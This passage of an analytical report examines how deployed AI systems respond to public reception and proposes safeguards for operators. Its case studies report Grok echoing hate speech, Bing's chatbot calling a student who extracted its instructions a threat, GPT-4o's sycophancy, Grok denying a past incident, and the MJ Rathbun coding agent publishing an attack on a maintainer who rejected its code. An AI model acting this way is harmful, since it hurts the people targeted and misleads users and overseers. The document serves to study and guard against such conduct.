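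Agents normally started with a "backstory", a set of instructions describing their personality. An agent's posts somewhat resembled its backstory in the first days, then less and less. Agents that followed one another also grew more alike, and their similarity increased about sixfold over a year. This happened even among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so shared starting instructions can't explain it.

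Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, which Li, Li and Zhou did not find on Moltbook. Memory could explain the difference, and so could time, since slow changes that build up over a year would not be visible in two weeks. But agents on Chirper.ai might also have grown more alike because their models changed or because the whole network turned to the same subjects. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would help separate these explanations.

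The study did not test whether agents changed after receiving likes. As with *MoltNet*, its evidence that posts move away from a backstory over time does not show that they move towards approval. Separating the effect of approval from everything else that changes on a live network would require an experiment that randomly assigns votes to agents known to read them.

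## Case reports of deployed systems reacting to their reception

Records of posts and votes rarely show what a system had read before it wrote. When a deployed system misbehaves in public, its developer can check the instructions and inputs involved, and a few developers have published what they found. These accounts describe a single event in more detail than a study of a whole network can. But the companies have reputations to protect, and outsiders usually can't repeat the checks.

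### Grok and the tone of a thread

xAI's chatbot Grok takes part in public conversations on X. Anyone can tag @grok in a post, and it often replies with a short post of its own. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes what happened on 8 July 2025. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had claimed that children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok's replies linked Jewish surnames to extremism, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem, and embraced the name "MechaHitler".

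Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from later that week, which was that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into the software that runs the @grok account. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three instructions: to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct", to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

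According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage the user. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

Grok saw its reception as text in its current context, since some of the posts that follow its own in a thread are reactions to it. If someone responds to an offensive joke with delight and asks for another, Grok would have to supply one to follow an instruction to match the tone. Nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that Grok saw likes or view counts. In this respect it resembled the people in Brady and colleagues' experiments, who copied the tone of their feed before receiving any likes.

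Some users pointed out to Grok that it had misidentified the person it called Cindy Steinberg and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. According to CBS News, Grok acknowledged the apparent error several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. If it had been correcting its mistakes, it would have stopped. It may instead have been matching the tone of the latest post, agreeing with a critic and then with the next troll. But the same contradiction would arise if the software didn't show the model its earlier admission when it wrote the later replies.

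The timing fits xAI's account. The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. Eastern, on 8 July. Czopek reports that Grok called its earlier posts an unacceptable error at around 6 p.m. Eastern. xAI published Grok's new instructions, but its statement included no results from the ablations, so readers can't tell how much each line contributed.

Other changes may have contributed. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who noticed that a larger change had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. Writing before xAI disclosed the old instructions, thezvi doubted that the new public instruction alone could have had such an effect, and thought xAI had probably also fine-tuned the model (trained it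 further on selected examples).

thezvi also reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. That supports xAI's claim that the fault lay outside the underlying model, provided that both versions used the same one. Musk seemed to disagree with his own company. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, according to Maginative (2025). The two accounts are compatible. Instructions to match a thread's tone could have set off the replies, and the model could have written them fluently because its training text contained many like them. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X and that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's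 responses.

After Grok returned, some users mocked the repair and called for "MechaHitler" to come back. Grok refused, and in one reply it blamed a bug for turning it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". Other users had drawn out that character a few days earlier, before Grok's instructions changed, which suggests that the new instructions made the difference. But xAI had also rebuilt other parts of the system and said that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted, so those changes may also have played a part.

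The usual precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the bot's commenting skills, The Intercept reports. These accounts show that Tay responded to hostile messages, but not that it changed because of how people received its posts.

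### Grok 4 looks up its surname

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the offensive posts. Users soon found that when they asked it to give its surname and no other text, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Tech Issues Today (2025) reported speculation that Grok had based the answer on what people were writing about the earlier episode, perhaps including jokes that called it "Grok Hitler".

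xAI confirmed this on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet for one, and its searches found a viral meme about the time it had called itself "MechaHitler". The public had turned Grok's own posts into a joke about its identity, and a newer model then took the joke as information about itself.

Grok 4 came out the day after the posts, so it could hardly have learned the joke in training and must have picked it up some other way. Alternatively, Grok 4 may already have tended towards such answers. The Intercept reports that on launch day it gave the one-word answer "Jews" when asked who was mainly responsible for mass migration to the West. That tendency might have made it more likely to accept the joke, but it doesn't explain why it would pick Hitler as a surname. Asking for its surname with web search switched off would have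 distinguished between the two explanations.

Grok 4 lacked a fact about itself and accepted what it found on the web. Nothing suggests that it was looking for approval, so the case is closer to a looping effect than to reception-seeking.

The statement described a similar fault in Grok 4. When a user asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok again searched for information about itself that it lacked, but here the influence came from the company's owner instead of the public.

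xAI responded to both faults by changing the instructions. Grok's answers now had to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". On questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, it was to distrust third-party sources on the web and X, avoid searching, and represent the identity it already knew. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

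The drawback of this fix is that outside sources about an AI system include accurate criticism as well as jokes. The Intercept reports that in the days after the offensive posts, Grok began telling users that the incident had never happened. The new instructions came later, so they did not cause these denials, but a model that is not allowed to look itself up has fewer ways to detect that such a denial is false.

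### Bing and the leaked instructions

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, persuaded it to reveal its confidential instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. He posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it knew and thought about him, it searched the web, found that he had published its rules, and told him that he was a potential threat to its integrity and confidentiality. Other users showed the chatbot news coverage of the leak, and it disputed the reports.

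The route is visible in the conversations because the chatbot referred to what it had found. It is less certain why it answered with hostility. Its instructions described its rules as confidential and permanent, so news of a leak conflicted with what Microsoft had told it to do. The hostility might therefore have come from those instructions rather than from a general sensitivity to criticism. Von Hagen's questions also invited a personal judgement.

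Microsoft's broader explanation for the Bing chatbot's odd replies that month was that long conversations could confuse it and that it sometimes reflected users' tone. The company then limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. This gave conversations less time to escalate but did not stop the chatbot from finding articles about itself. Unlike Grok, Bing needed no instruction to match a user's tone, which suggests that models may do so to some extent by default.

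### OpenAI and the thumbs-up

GPT-4o's reception changed the model without it needing to read anything about itself. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI turned users' ratings into a training reward, then relied on users' reactions when deciding to launch it. OpenAI's two statements and later reporting explain why the company's checks did not stop the release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's fuller statement a few days later added that the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

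An invented example shows how two changes that look harmless can combine to favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users would rate them 5 and 9. If the developer adds a fifth of the user rating to the main reward, the honest answer still scores higher, by 9.0 to 8.8. If the developer instead changes the model's memory in a way that gives the flattering answer an extra 0.3 points, the honest answer also scores higher, by 8.0 to 7.3. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 9.1 to 9.0. A developer who tested each change separately would have no reason to reject either.

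OpenAI's statements show that users' ratings were used in the training, but not that they were the main cause, because OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

The company had checked the update in several ways before launch, and OpenAI describes what each check missed.

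| Check before launch | What OpenAI found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good results | The tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Their concerns were more about tone and style |
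| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None at this stage | Research on related problems had not reached the launch process |

The user trial could not be an independent check on the training, because both relied on what users liked. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, a model that learned to flatter will do well in a trial with similar people. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard.

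*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

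OpenAI had written that test users liked the model, whereas the newspaper emphasized that they returned to it. Both accounts could describe the same tests, since OpenAI says it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Return visits are the hardest of these to interpret, because a person may come back for useful answers or because the model agrees with them more readily than other people do.

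Praise can mislead a developer as well. In March 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's republication of the investigation. The Decoder describes these emails as a warning sign, because the chatbot was validating delusions.

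The emails arrived a month before the April update, so the update's new reward can't have caused the behaviour they describe. OpenAI said in its first statement that it teaches its models partly through signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval may have shaped earlier versions too. But those versions could also have become agreeable for other reasons, such as the example answers in their training.

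OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of each update. It planned to use more feedback as well, by giving long-term satisfaction more weight in training, letting volunteers try models early and letting users choose among several personalities. But flattery can satisfy people for a long time, and volunteers may like it as much as anyone else. The promise to block launches is therefore the more important change, because it allows concerns about a model's behaviour to overrule users' approval.

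A small, vocal group of devoted users helped keep GPT-4o available when OpenAI first tried to remove it. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people.

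### The coding agent and the matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a small speed improvement to the project. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

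Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published attacking Shambaugh. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were not welcome as contributors. The agent had learned of the rejection from GitHub, where the project keeps its code, so it was responding to how its work had been received, though to one reader's decision rather than an audience's approval or attention.

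It is harder to establish whether the agent chose that response, because nobody has published a log of what it read and how it reasoned. Shambaugh used a method sent in by a reader to reconstruct the agent's activity from public GitHub data. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running without constant supervision, but the operator could still have sent it a single message, or told it earlier to hit back at anyone who got in the way.

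Whether a person ordered the attack matters a great deal for understanding how agents respond to their reception. If someone did, the episode shows only how the operator reacted to the rejection. Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than many people think, since targeted harassment has become easy in either case.

The operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably did act on its own, according to The Decoder, which printed part of its persona file, SOUL.md. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech, with few limits beyond a ban on leaking private information and a crude instruction to be decent. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with this persona would write a rant about somebody who had rejected its code. 404 Media was more cautious about the agent's autonomy,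 noting that people had been behind much of the supposedly remarkable behaviour on Moltbook.

The persona may have changed before the rejection. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes a statement to the agent that the file "is yours to evolve". The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, but assumed that some of the drift happened after the agent joined Moltbook. If so, contact with other agents had made MJ Rathbun more combative. But without a history of the file, this is a guess, and the operator had a reason to prefer an explanation that spread the blame.

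The agent's conduct after the public reaction is also ambiguous. It soon posted an apology to Shambaugh, then kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about its experiences. Later, in a comment on its own website's code, it wrote that its operator had told it to work out problems with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". This guidance came after the attack. The same comment claimed that the agent had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the comment.

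If the operator did intervene, the public criticism may have affected the agent mainly by alarming a person who could edit its instructions. The same doubt applies to the AI Village's YouTube agents, which began checking their videos more carefully after staff rebuked them. MJ Rathbun's apology is better evidence of a direct response, since the agent could read the criticism on GitHub, but a private message from the operator might equally have prompted it.

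Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog post instead of to his account or the full discussion. An agent that looked up its reception could therefore have found either condemnation or support, depending on which pages it read first.

Some of the commentary was also false. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that included AI-invented quotations from Shambaugh, then withdrew it, and its reporter apologized. Other text may have been posted to interfere with AIs that read it. Shambaugh found that chatbots often stopped partway when asked to research the affair. Two commenters on his blog blamed people who had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, and one of them also described many attempts to give the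 agent hidden commands. An agent that studies its own reception therefore can't assume that everyone who writes about it is saying what they think.

### From single cases to frequencies

These episodes became public because they were shocking or harmful. thezvi admits that the Grok examples were cherry-picked and that users had partly engineered them, since people could try as often as they liked to provoke an outrageous reply. Messages to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show what caused the reply.

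Screenshots alone can't show how often a system behaves this way. Suppose users publish screenshots of 100 offensive replies that a chatbot wrote in one day. Those are 1 in 10,000 of its replies if it wrote a million that day, but 1 in 1,000 if it wrote 100,000. Users also don't publish every offensive reply. An estimate would require a random sample of all the system's replies, along with the posts it had read before writing each one.

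Reported cases would also miss most slow drift. An agent that drops its caveats one by one because plainer posts do better will not make the news, and its operator may see the change as progress. The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle, attracted attention because the change was abrupt and millions of people could compare the new version with the old one.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a system's reception can affect its behavior by a particular route. The Grok 4 surname case shows this for web searches, because xAI identified the search as the source and the timing makes training an unlikely one. OpenAI's account shows it for ratings that a developer builds into training, though the size of their effect is unknown. Estimating how common such reactions are would also require unreported cases in which an agent read praise or mockery of itself and did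 not change its behavior.

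## Tests and safeguards for operators, developers and platforms

Cutting an agent off from its audience would be the surest way to stop it from seeking approval, but it would also prevent the agent from learning about mistakes that its readers point out. xAI's instruction that Grok should avoid looking itself up had this drawback, since some of what people write about Grok is accurate criticism.

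An operator can avoid most of the problem by separating information from approval. Suppose an agent writes that a medical trial had 4,000 patients, and a reader comments that it had 400. The agent can check the comment against the published trial, and the number of likes the comment gets doesn't affect whether it is true. If likes on the agent's post rise from 10 to 50, the agent has nothing to check. Some comments also express only approval or disapproval, such as "Love this" or "you're wrong" with no reason given.

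One test for any change an agent makes is whether it would still be justified if the engagement counts were hidden. Correcting a misstated number of patients passes, but dropping caveats because they reduce likes fails. A harder case is an agent that shortens its posts after several long ones do badly. If readers keep asking questions that a post's sixth paragraph already answers, the agent has a reason to move the answer up, regardless of likes. If likes are the only evidence for shortening the posts, the change fails the test, though it may be harmless and the operator may still want it.

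A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any change after the fact, so the agent shouldn't judge its own changes. The operator could instead show a reviewer both versions of a post, the sources and the readers' comments, but hide the engagement counts and which version is newer. The counts can still be useful for other purposes. For example, the operator should investigate if views of every post fall to zero overnight, because something has probably broken.

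A tester can also plant objections under an agent's posts and see which ones it accepts. Half of the objections are correct and half are wrong, and half of each kind appear with many likes. An agent might produce these invented results:

| Objection | Accepted when it has many likes | Accepted when it has few likes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong | 40% | 10% |

Being correct raises an objection's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and being popular raises it by 30. The figures would be the same in both columns if the agent only corrected errors, and the same in both rows if it only sought approval. The test must use objections that the agent can check against a source, because giving some weight to popularity may be reasonable when it can't check.

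### An experiment with identical copies

Because an agent can be copied, unlike a journalist, researchers can test how audience figures affect its writing. They copy its model, persona file, memory and tools, and have each copy write about the same subjects. The software that returns their figures shows some copies their true counts. It shows others their own counts shuffled among their posts, so the 50 likes for a post about owls may appear next to a post about town history. The rest see no counts.

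| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| True counts and shuffled counts | Agents learn which of their posts the audience liked |
| Shuffled counts and no counts | Seeing numbers changes the writing, even when the numbers are uninformative |
| No counts and the original agent | The agent drifts for reasons unrelated to counts |

The analysis of Net Progress on Moltbook also used shuffled votes, but the researchers shuffled them after the agents had finished posting. In this experiment, the shuffling happens before a copy sees the figures, so it can affect what the copy writes next. The experiment therefore tests cause and effect directly, and it could test several of the six predictions drawn from the human evidence, including the one about agents treating random differences as lessons.

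After a set number of rounds, all the copies write about new subjects. Raters then check the posts for false claims without knowing which group wrote them or how many likes they got. The researchers must also stop the copies from finding their like counts in other ways, such as by opening their own profile pages. If some copies receive readers' corrections, all of them should, or the experiment won't separate the effect of information from the effect of approval.

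Suppose that 2% of posts are false in one group and 5% in another. With n posts in each group and an average rate p of 3.5%, the difference divided by its standard error is

z = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

| Posts per group | False posts expected | z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 and 10 | 1.6 | 37% |
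| 600 | 12 and 30 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 50 | 3.7 | 95% |

If the rate of falsehood more than doubled, the experiment would probably detect the change with 1,000 posts per group but would probably miss it with 200. Checking three groups of 1,000 posts would take 250 hours at five minutes per post.

These figures assume that the posts are independent, but posts by the same copy are correlated. For example, a copy whose notes say that bold claims work will make them repeatedly. If the correlation between posts by one copy is 0.05 and each of 20 copies writes 50 posts, the 1,000 posts are equivalent to only about 290 independent ones, and z falls to 2.0. With 100 copies writing 10 posts each, z is 3.0. It is therefore better to spread the same number of posts over more copies, as long as each copy has had enough rounds to learn something before the final test.

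Running hundreds of near-identical accounts on a real network would annoy its users and probably break its rules, so most researchers would have to use a simulated audience. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a broadly similar experiment on readers instead of writers in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. To study how to get people to engage with reliable news, they created 15,000 simulated users on GPT-4o-mini and randomly gave each one of five feeds. In each of 20 rounds, every user received 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow.

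| Feed | Users in the analysis | Share of actions that involved news |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2,447 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2,852 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 2,827 | 12.0% |
| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 2,831 | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top of the feed | 2,878 | 40.8% |

Each of the last two feeds differs from the second in only one respect, so comparing them with it shows how much the celebrity's name or the position contributed by itself. Li, Wertz and colleagues also compared the simulated effect of adding posts with a field experiment on YouTube. In that experiment, each extra percentage point of news in people's feeds raised news's share of their viewing by 1.36 points. Among simulated users, the corresponding rise in share of engagement was 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The similarity is encouraging, but the two experiments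 measured different behaviour, and there was no comparable human experiment for the celebrity names or the position.

The experiment did not test hiding counts, and every post showed its likes, reposts and comments. It is useful here mainly because a study of copied agents could have the same problem with post order. In the unmodified feed, 70% of actions went to the first three posts, and a post in the top position did equally well whether or not it was news. The model read the whole feed at once, so it may have been responding to what came first in its input. If software lists an agent's most popular posts first, a copy could imitate them because of their position rather than their likes, so the order should be random.

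The other problem is dropouts. Li, Wertz and colleagues left out users who never acted. If each group started with 3,000 users, this removed 553 from the unmodified feed but only 122 to 173 from each of the others. In their study, the exclusion probably made the effects look slightly smaller, because it removed mostly zeros from the comparison group. In a study of copies, those that saw poor counts might stop posting, and leaving them out would hide one way agents respond to a bad reception.

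### Trials that hid likes from people

Several platforms have hidden information about likes, but they differ in what they hide and from whom. Instagram's test began in Canada in May 2019 and spread to Ireland, Italy, Japan, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand, according to Fortune (2019). Instagram said it wanted people to post more authentic material instead of whatever would draw the most likes. But the advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit noted that people could still open a private list of who had liked their own posts. People could therefore still learn from their likes, even though the test removed the public comparison.

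Instagram tested hiding likes, found no particular effect on well-being, and later made hiding them optional. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, the artist Ben Grosser, who has built software that removes such numbers from social media, objects that the test left every other number in the interface in place. He argues that a company hoping to find no effect would have designed the test in much the same way. Well-being is also the wrong outcome for judging whether likes change what people write. Wallace and Buil's experiment in *Hiding Instagram Likes* has the same limitation, since it measured negative feelings and loneliness among 280 American users.

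In 2024, X hid who had liked a post but kept showing how many people had. This might have made people freer to like posts that could embarrass them, such as those by partisan accounts. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) tested this with 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts. It compared the change in likes on risky posts with the change on other posts over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences) and found no detectable increase. In a survey experiment, 203 users reported being somewhat more willing to like risky posts in private, but not by enough to change the average likelihood of a like significantly.

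For an agent that reads its likes, this suggests that the change at X did not greatly alter what the count rewarded. It is not evidence about the effect of hiding the count from the agent. None of these trials hid authors' own figures from them and then examined what they wrote, which is what an operator would do with an agent.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), write that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, whereas randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. A trial that changes what a few users see may miss an effect that depends on how everyone behaves. If one person can't see likes but everyone else still posts to get likes, that person's feed will be much the same as before.

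### Six changes to a simulated platform

In a simulation, researchers can change the whole platform at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 users running on GPT-4o-mini, with personas based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed, and half from popular posts by accounts they didn't follow.

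The network soon developed familiar problems without any elaborate recommendation system. Users mostly followed people of their own party. About 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies five times each, in more extreme forms than a real company would be likely to adopt.

| Change | Main result |
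|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in order of time | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Partisanship mattered less and parties mixed slightly more, but attention became more concentrated |
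| Hide repost and follower counts | Little effect on any of the three problems |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect on any of the three problems |

Hiding the counts did change some behaviour. When choosing between reposting and posting, simulated users reposted 58.6% of the time, up from 52.5%, and they also followed others more readily. Their stated reasons suggest that they had been using follower counts to decide who was worth following and became less choosy without them. This is a drawback for platforms that hide counts from readers. Karen North, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, made a related objection to Instagram's test in 2019, telling Fortune that people use likes and view counts to see what is popular.

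Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems come from how reposting builds the network. People repost what provokes them, and those reposts bring the author new followers, who then see more of the same. Hiding a number does not stop this process.

The result is little evidence about the effect of hiding an agent's figures from the agent. The simulation hid the counts from users reading posts, and it measured who followed and reposted whom. It did not test whether users who could see their own reposts went on to write more of what had earned them. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that language models are hard to validate as stand-ins for people, and describe their findings as a starting point. The findings do support the more cautious conclusion that even if an operator keeps an agent from reacting to its audience, the platform will still give the most provocative agents the most readers.

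### Filtering and pooling what the agent sees

Operators have at least six ways to limit reception-seeking. Researchers have tested versions of one, hiding counts, on people and simulated users, but not as a way to keep a public agent from drifting. The other five are best treated as untested proposals, because none of the experiments discussed so far tried them against reception-seeking. The case for them rests on arithmetic, related experience and common sense.

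Approval is different from information, so it makes sense to hide the counts from the agent but pass on corrections. Void's software already does part of this by dropping likes and passing on replies. The filter is hard to design, because a strict one will discard a correct objection if the reader was rude, and a loose one will let through a hundred comments that only express approval. The number of comments is also a count, so the filter might merge ten comments about the same error into one and attach the source they cite. The agent should still check the claim, because ten people can repeat the same mistake or organize a campaign.

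Even with a perfect filter, an agent could get information about its reception from other sources, including the tone of a thread, web searches and the operator's own edits. The filter would also remove some useful information. A public health agent is failing at its job if nobody reads its accurate warnings, and it can't detect this without readership figures.

An operator who wants the agent to see some figures can delay them and combine them over many posts, which reduces the effect of luck. In the earlier example, an agent wrote ten posts in each of two equally good styles, and about half the time chance put one style at least 3 likes per post ahead. With 100 posts in each style, that would happen only about 3% of the time. An agent that posted every two hours would need about 17 days to write all 200. Corrections shouldn't have to wait that long, so the operator would delay only the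 counts.

Pooling feedback can't help when readers really do prefer worse posts. If provocative posts average 14 likes and careful ones 10, more data will only make the agent more confident that provocative posts do better. Pooling is a reasonable safeguard when samples are small and likes track quality.

### Dividing the work

A third option is to have a separate component read the figures and pass no numbers to the writing agent. It would report only certain things, such as broken links, statements readers have disputed and questions that keep coming up.

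This safeguard could fail as it did in Christin's New York newsroom, where the audience could still influence the site through editors who set traffic targets. If the component that reads the figures is also allowed to give advice, it can reveal which posts were liked by recommending more posts like Tuesday's. A fixed form with no room for advice would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude some useful advice. The operator also has to pay for a second model and check that it classifies comments correctly.

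An agent with broad powers might get round the division by asking another program to fetch its figures. OpenAI has added a note on this to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. A rule like this helps only if the operator has made the restriction explicit. Blocking access to the figures is safer than asking the agent not to look at them.

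Operators can also require a person to approve any change to the agent's persona or long-term memory files. The agent uses these files to keep what it learns from one session to the next, so checking changes to them addresses lasting drift more directly than checking each post. Requiring approval would also create a record of edits. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the agent's persona file, and such a record would have shown the date.

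People who approve small edits one at a time can miss how much the file has changed overall. If each of 50 edits rewrites a random 1% of the file, about 40% of the original text will be gone, even though no single edit looked important. The reviewer should compare each proposed version with the original file as well as the latest one. Hiding the agent's engagement figures during the review would also help. The main drawback is the time this takes, and people who have approved 200 harmless edits may stop reading the next ones carefully.

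### Comparing the agent with an unchanged copy

An operator can detect slow drift by keeping a copy of the agent as it was at launch and running it privately each month. The operator gives the copy and the live agent the same 50 subjects and asks a reviewer which post in each pair is more provocative, without revealing which agent wrote which. If nothing has changed, the reviewer should pick the live agent's post about 25 times, and would pick it 33 or more times in less than 2% of tests. This takes far fewer posts than the experiment on false claims, because every pair gives some evidence about tone, while most posts contain no false claim.

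Asking the agent whether it has changed would be easier but much less reliable, since Baines and colleagues found that a model can endorse a charter while breaking it.

The closest practical experience comes from developers who watch for changes between versions. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In January 2026, by contrast, the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT's Extended mode while changing other settings, and did not restore it until 4 February.

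That accident also shows a limit of the method. If an operator rents a model from a developer, the developer's updates may change both the live agent and the saved one. Comparing them will still reveal differences in persona and memory, but not drift in the weights they share. The developer may also retire the model, and then the launch version can no longer run as it was. An operator who downloads a model with public weights avoids both problems but has to supply the computers.

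A difference between the two versions doesn't prove that the audience caused it. The live agent has read months of news, and its memory may have changed for good reasons. To find the cause, an operator needs a third copy that goes through the same months without seeing its reception, which is a small version of the experiment with copies.

### Disclosing the target

The builder of @moltybuilds90 published the agent's goal of 10,000 followers. Readers who know this can be more sceptical when the agent says something surprising, and researchers know which behaviour to look for. A useful disclosure would include the metric, whether the agent or the operator acts on it, and the date of the last change.

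Disclosing an agent's target probably won't restrain anybody by itself. U.S. News published the weights in its law school formula, and the schools used them to decide which numbers to raise. Disclosure would also make it easier for outsiders to steer the agent by organizing likes for false or offensive posts. This is a reason to disclose the safeguards along with the target, and perhaps to keep some details of the filter private.

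### Developers' published principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to pursue approval or attention for its own sake. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, though some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

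These passages mostly concern people who talk to Claude directly. The readers of a public agent are usually outsiders whose instructions Claude has no duty to follow. The constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards such people, and to treat any instructions in the material it reads as information, so a comment demanding more posts about a scandal does not oblige Claude to write them. But a like contains no instruction, so this rule doesn't settle how much weight Claude should give it.

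Operators can give Claude a persona and a goal, and Claude should generally follow even unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Gaining 10,000 followers is an ordinary business goal, so an operator is free to choose it, but Claude would still have to avoid deceiving people while pursuing it.

Publishing a principle also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In figures quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, but this rose to 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality. An operator could apply the same criteria to an agent's public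 replies. The wide range suggests checking each subject separately, since a low average could hide a serious problem in one of them.

OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec in September 2025. The company explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model, which developers and users cannot override.

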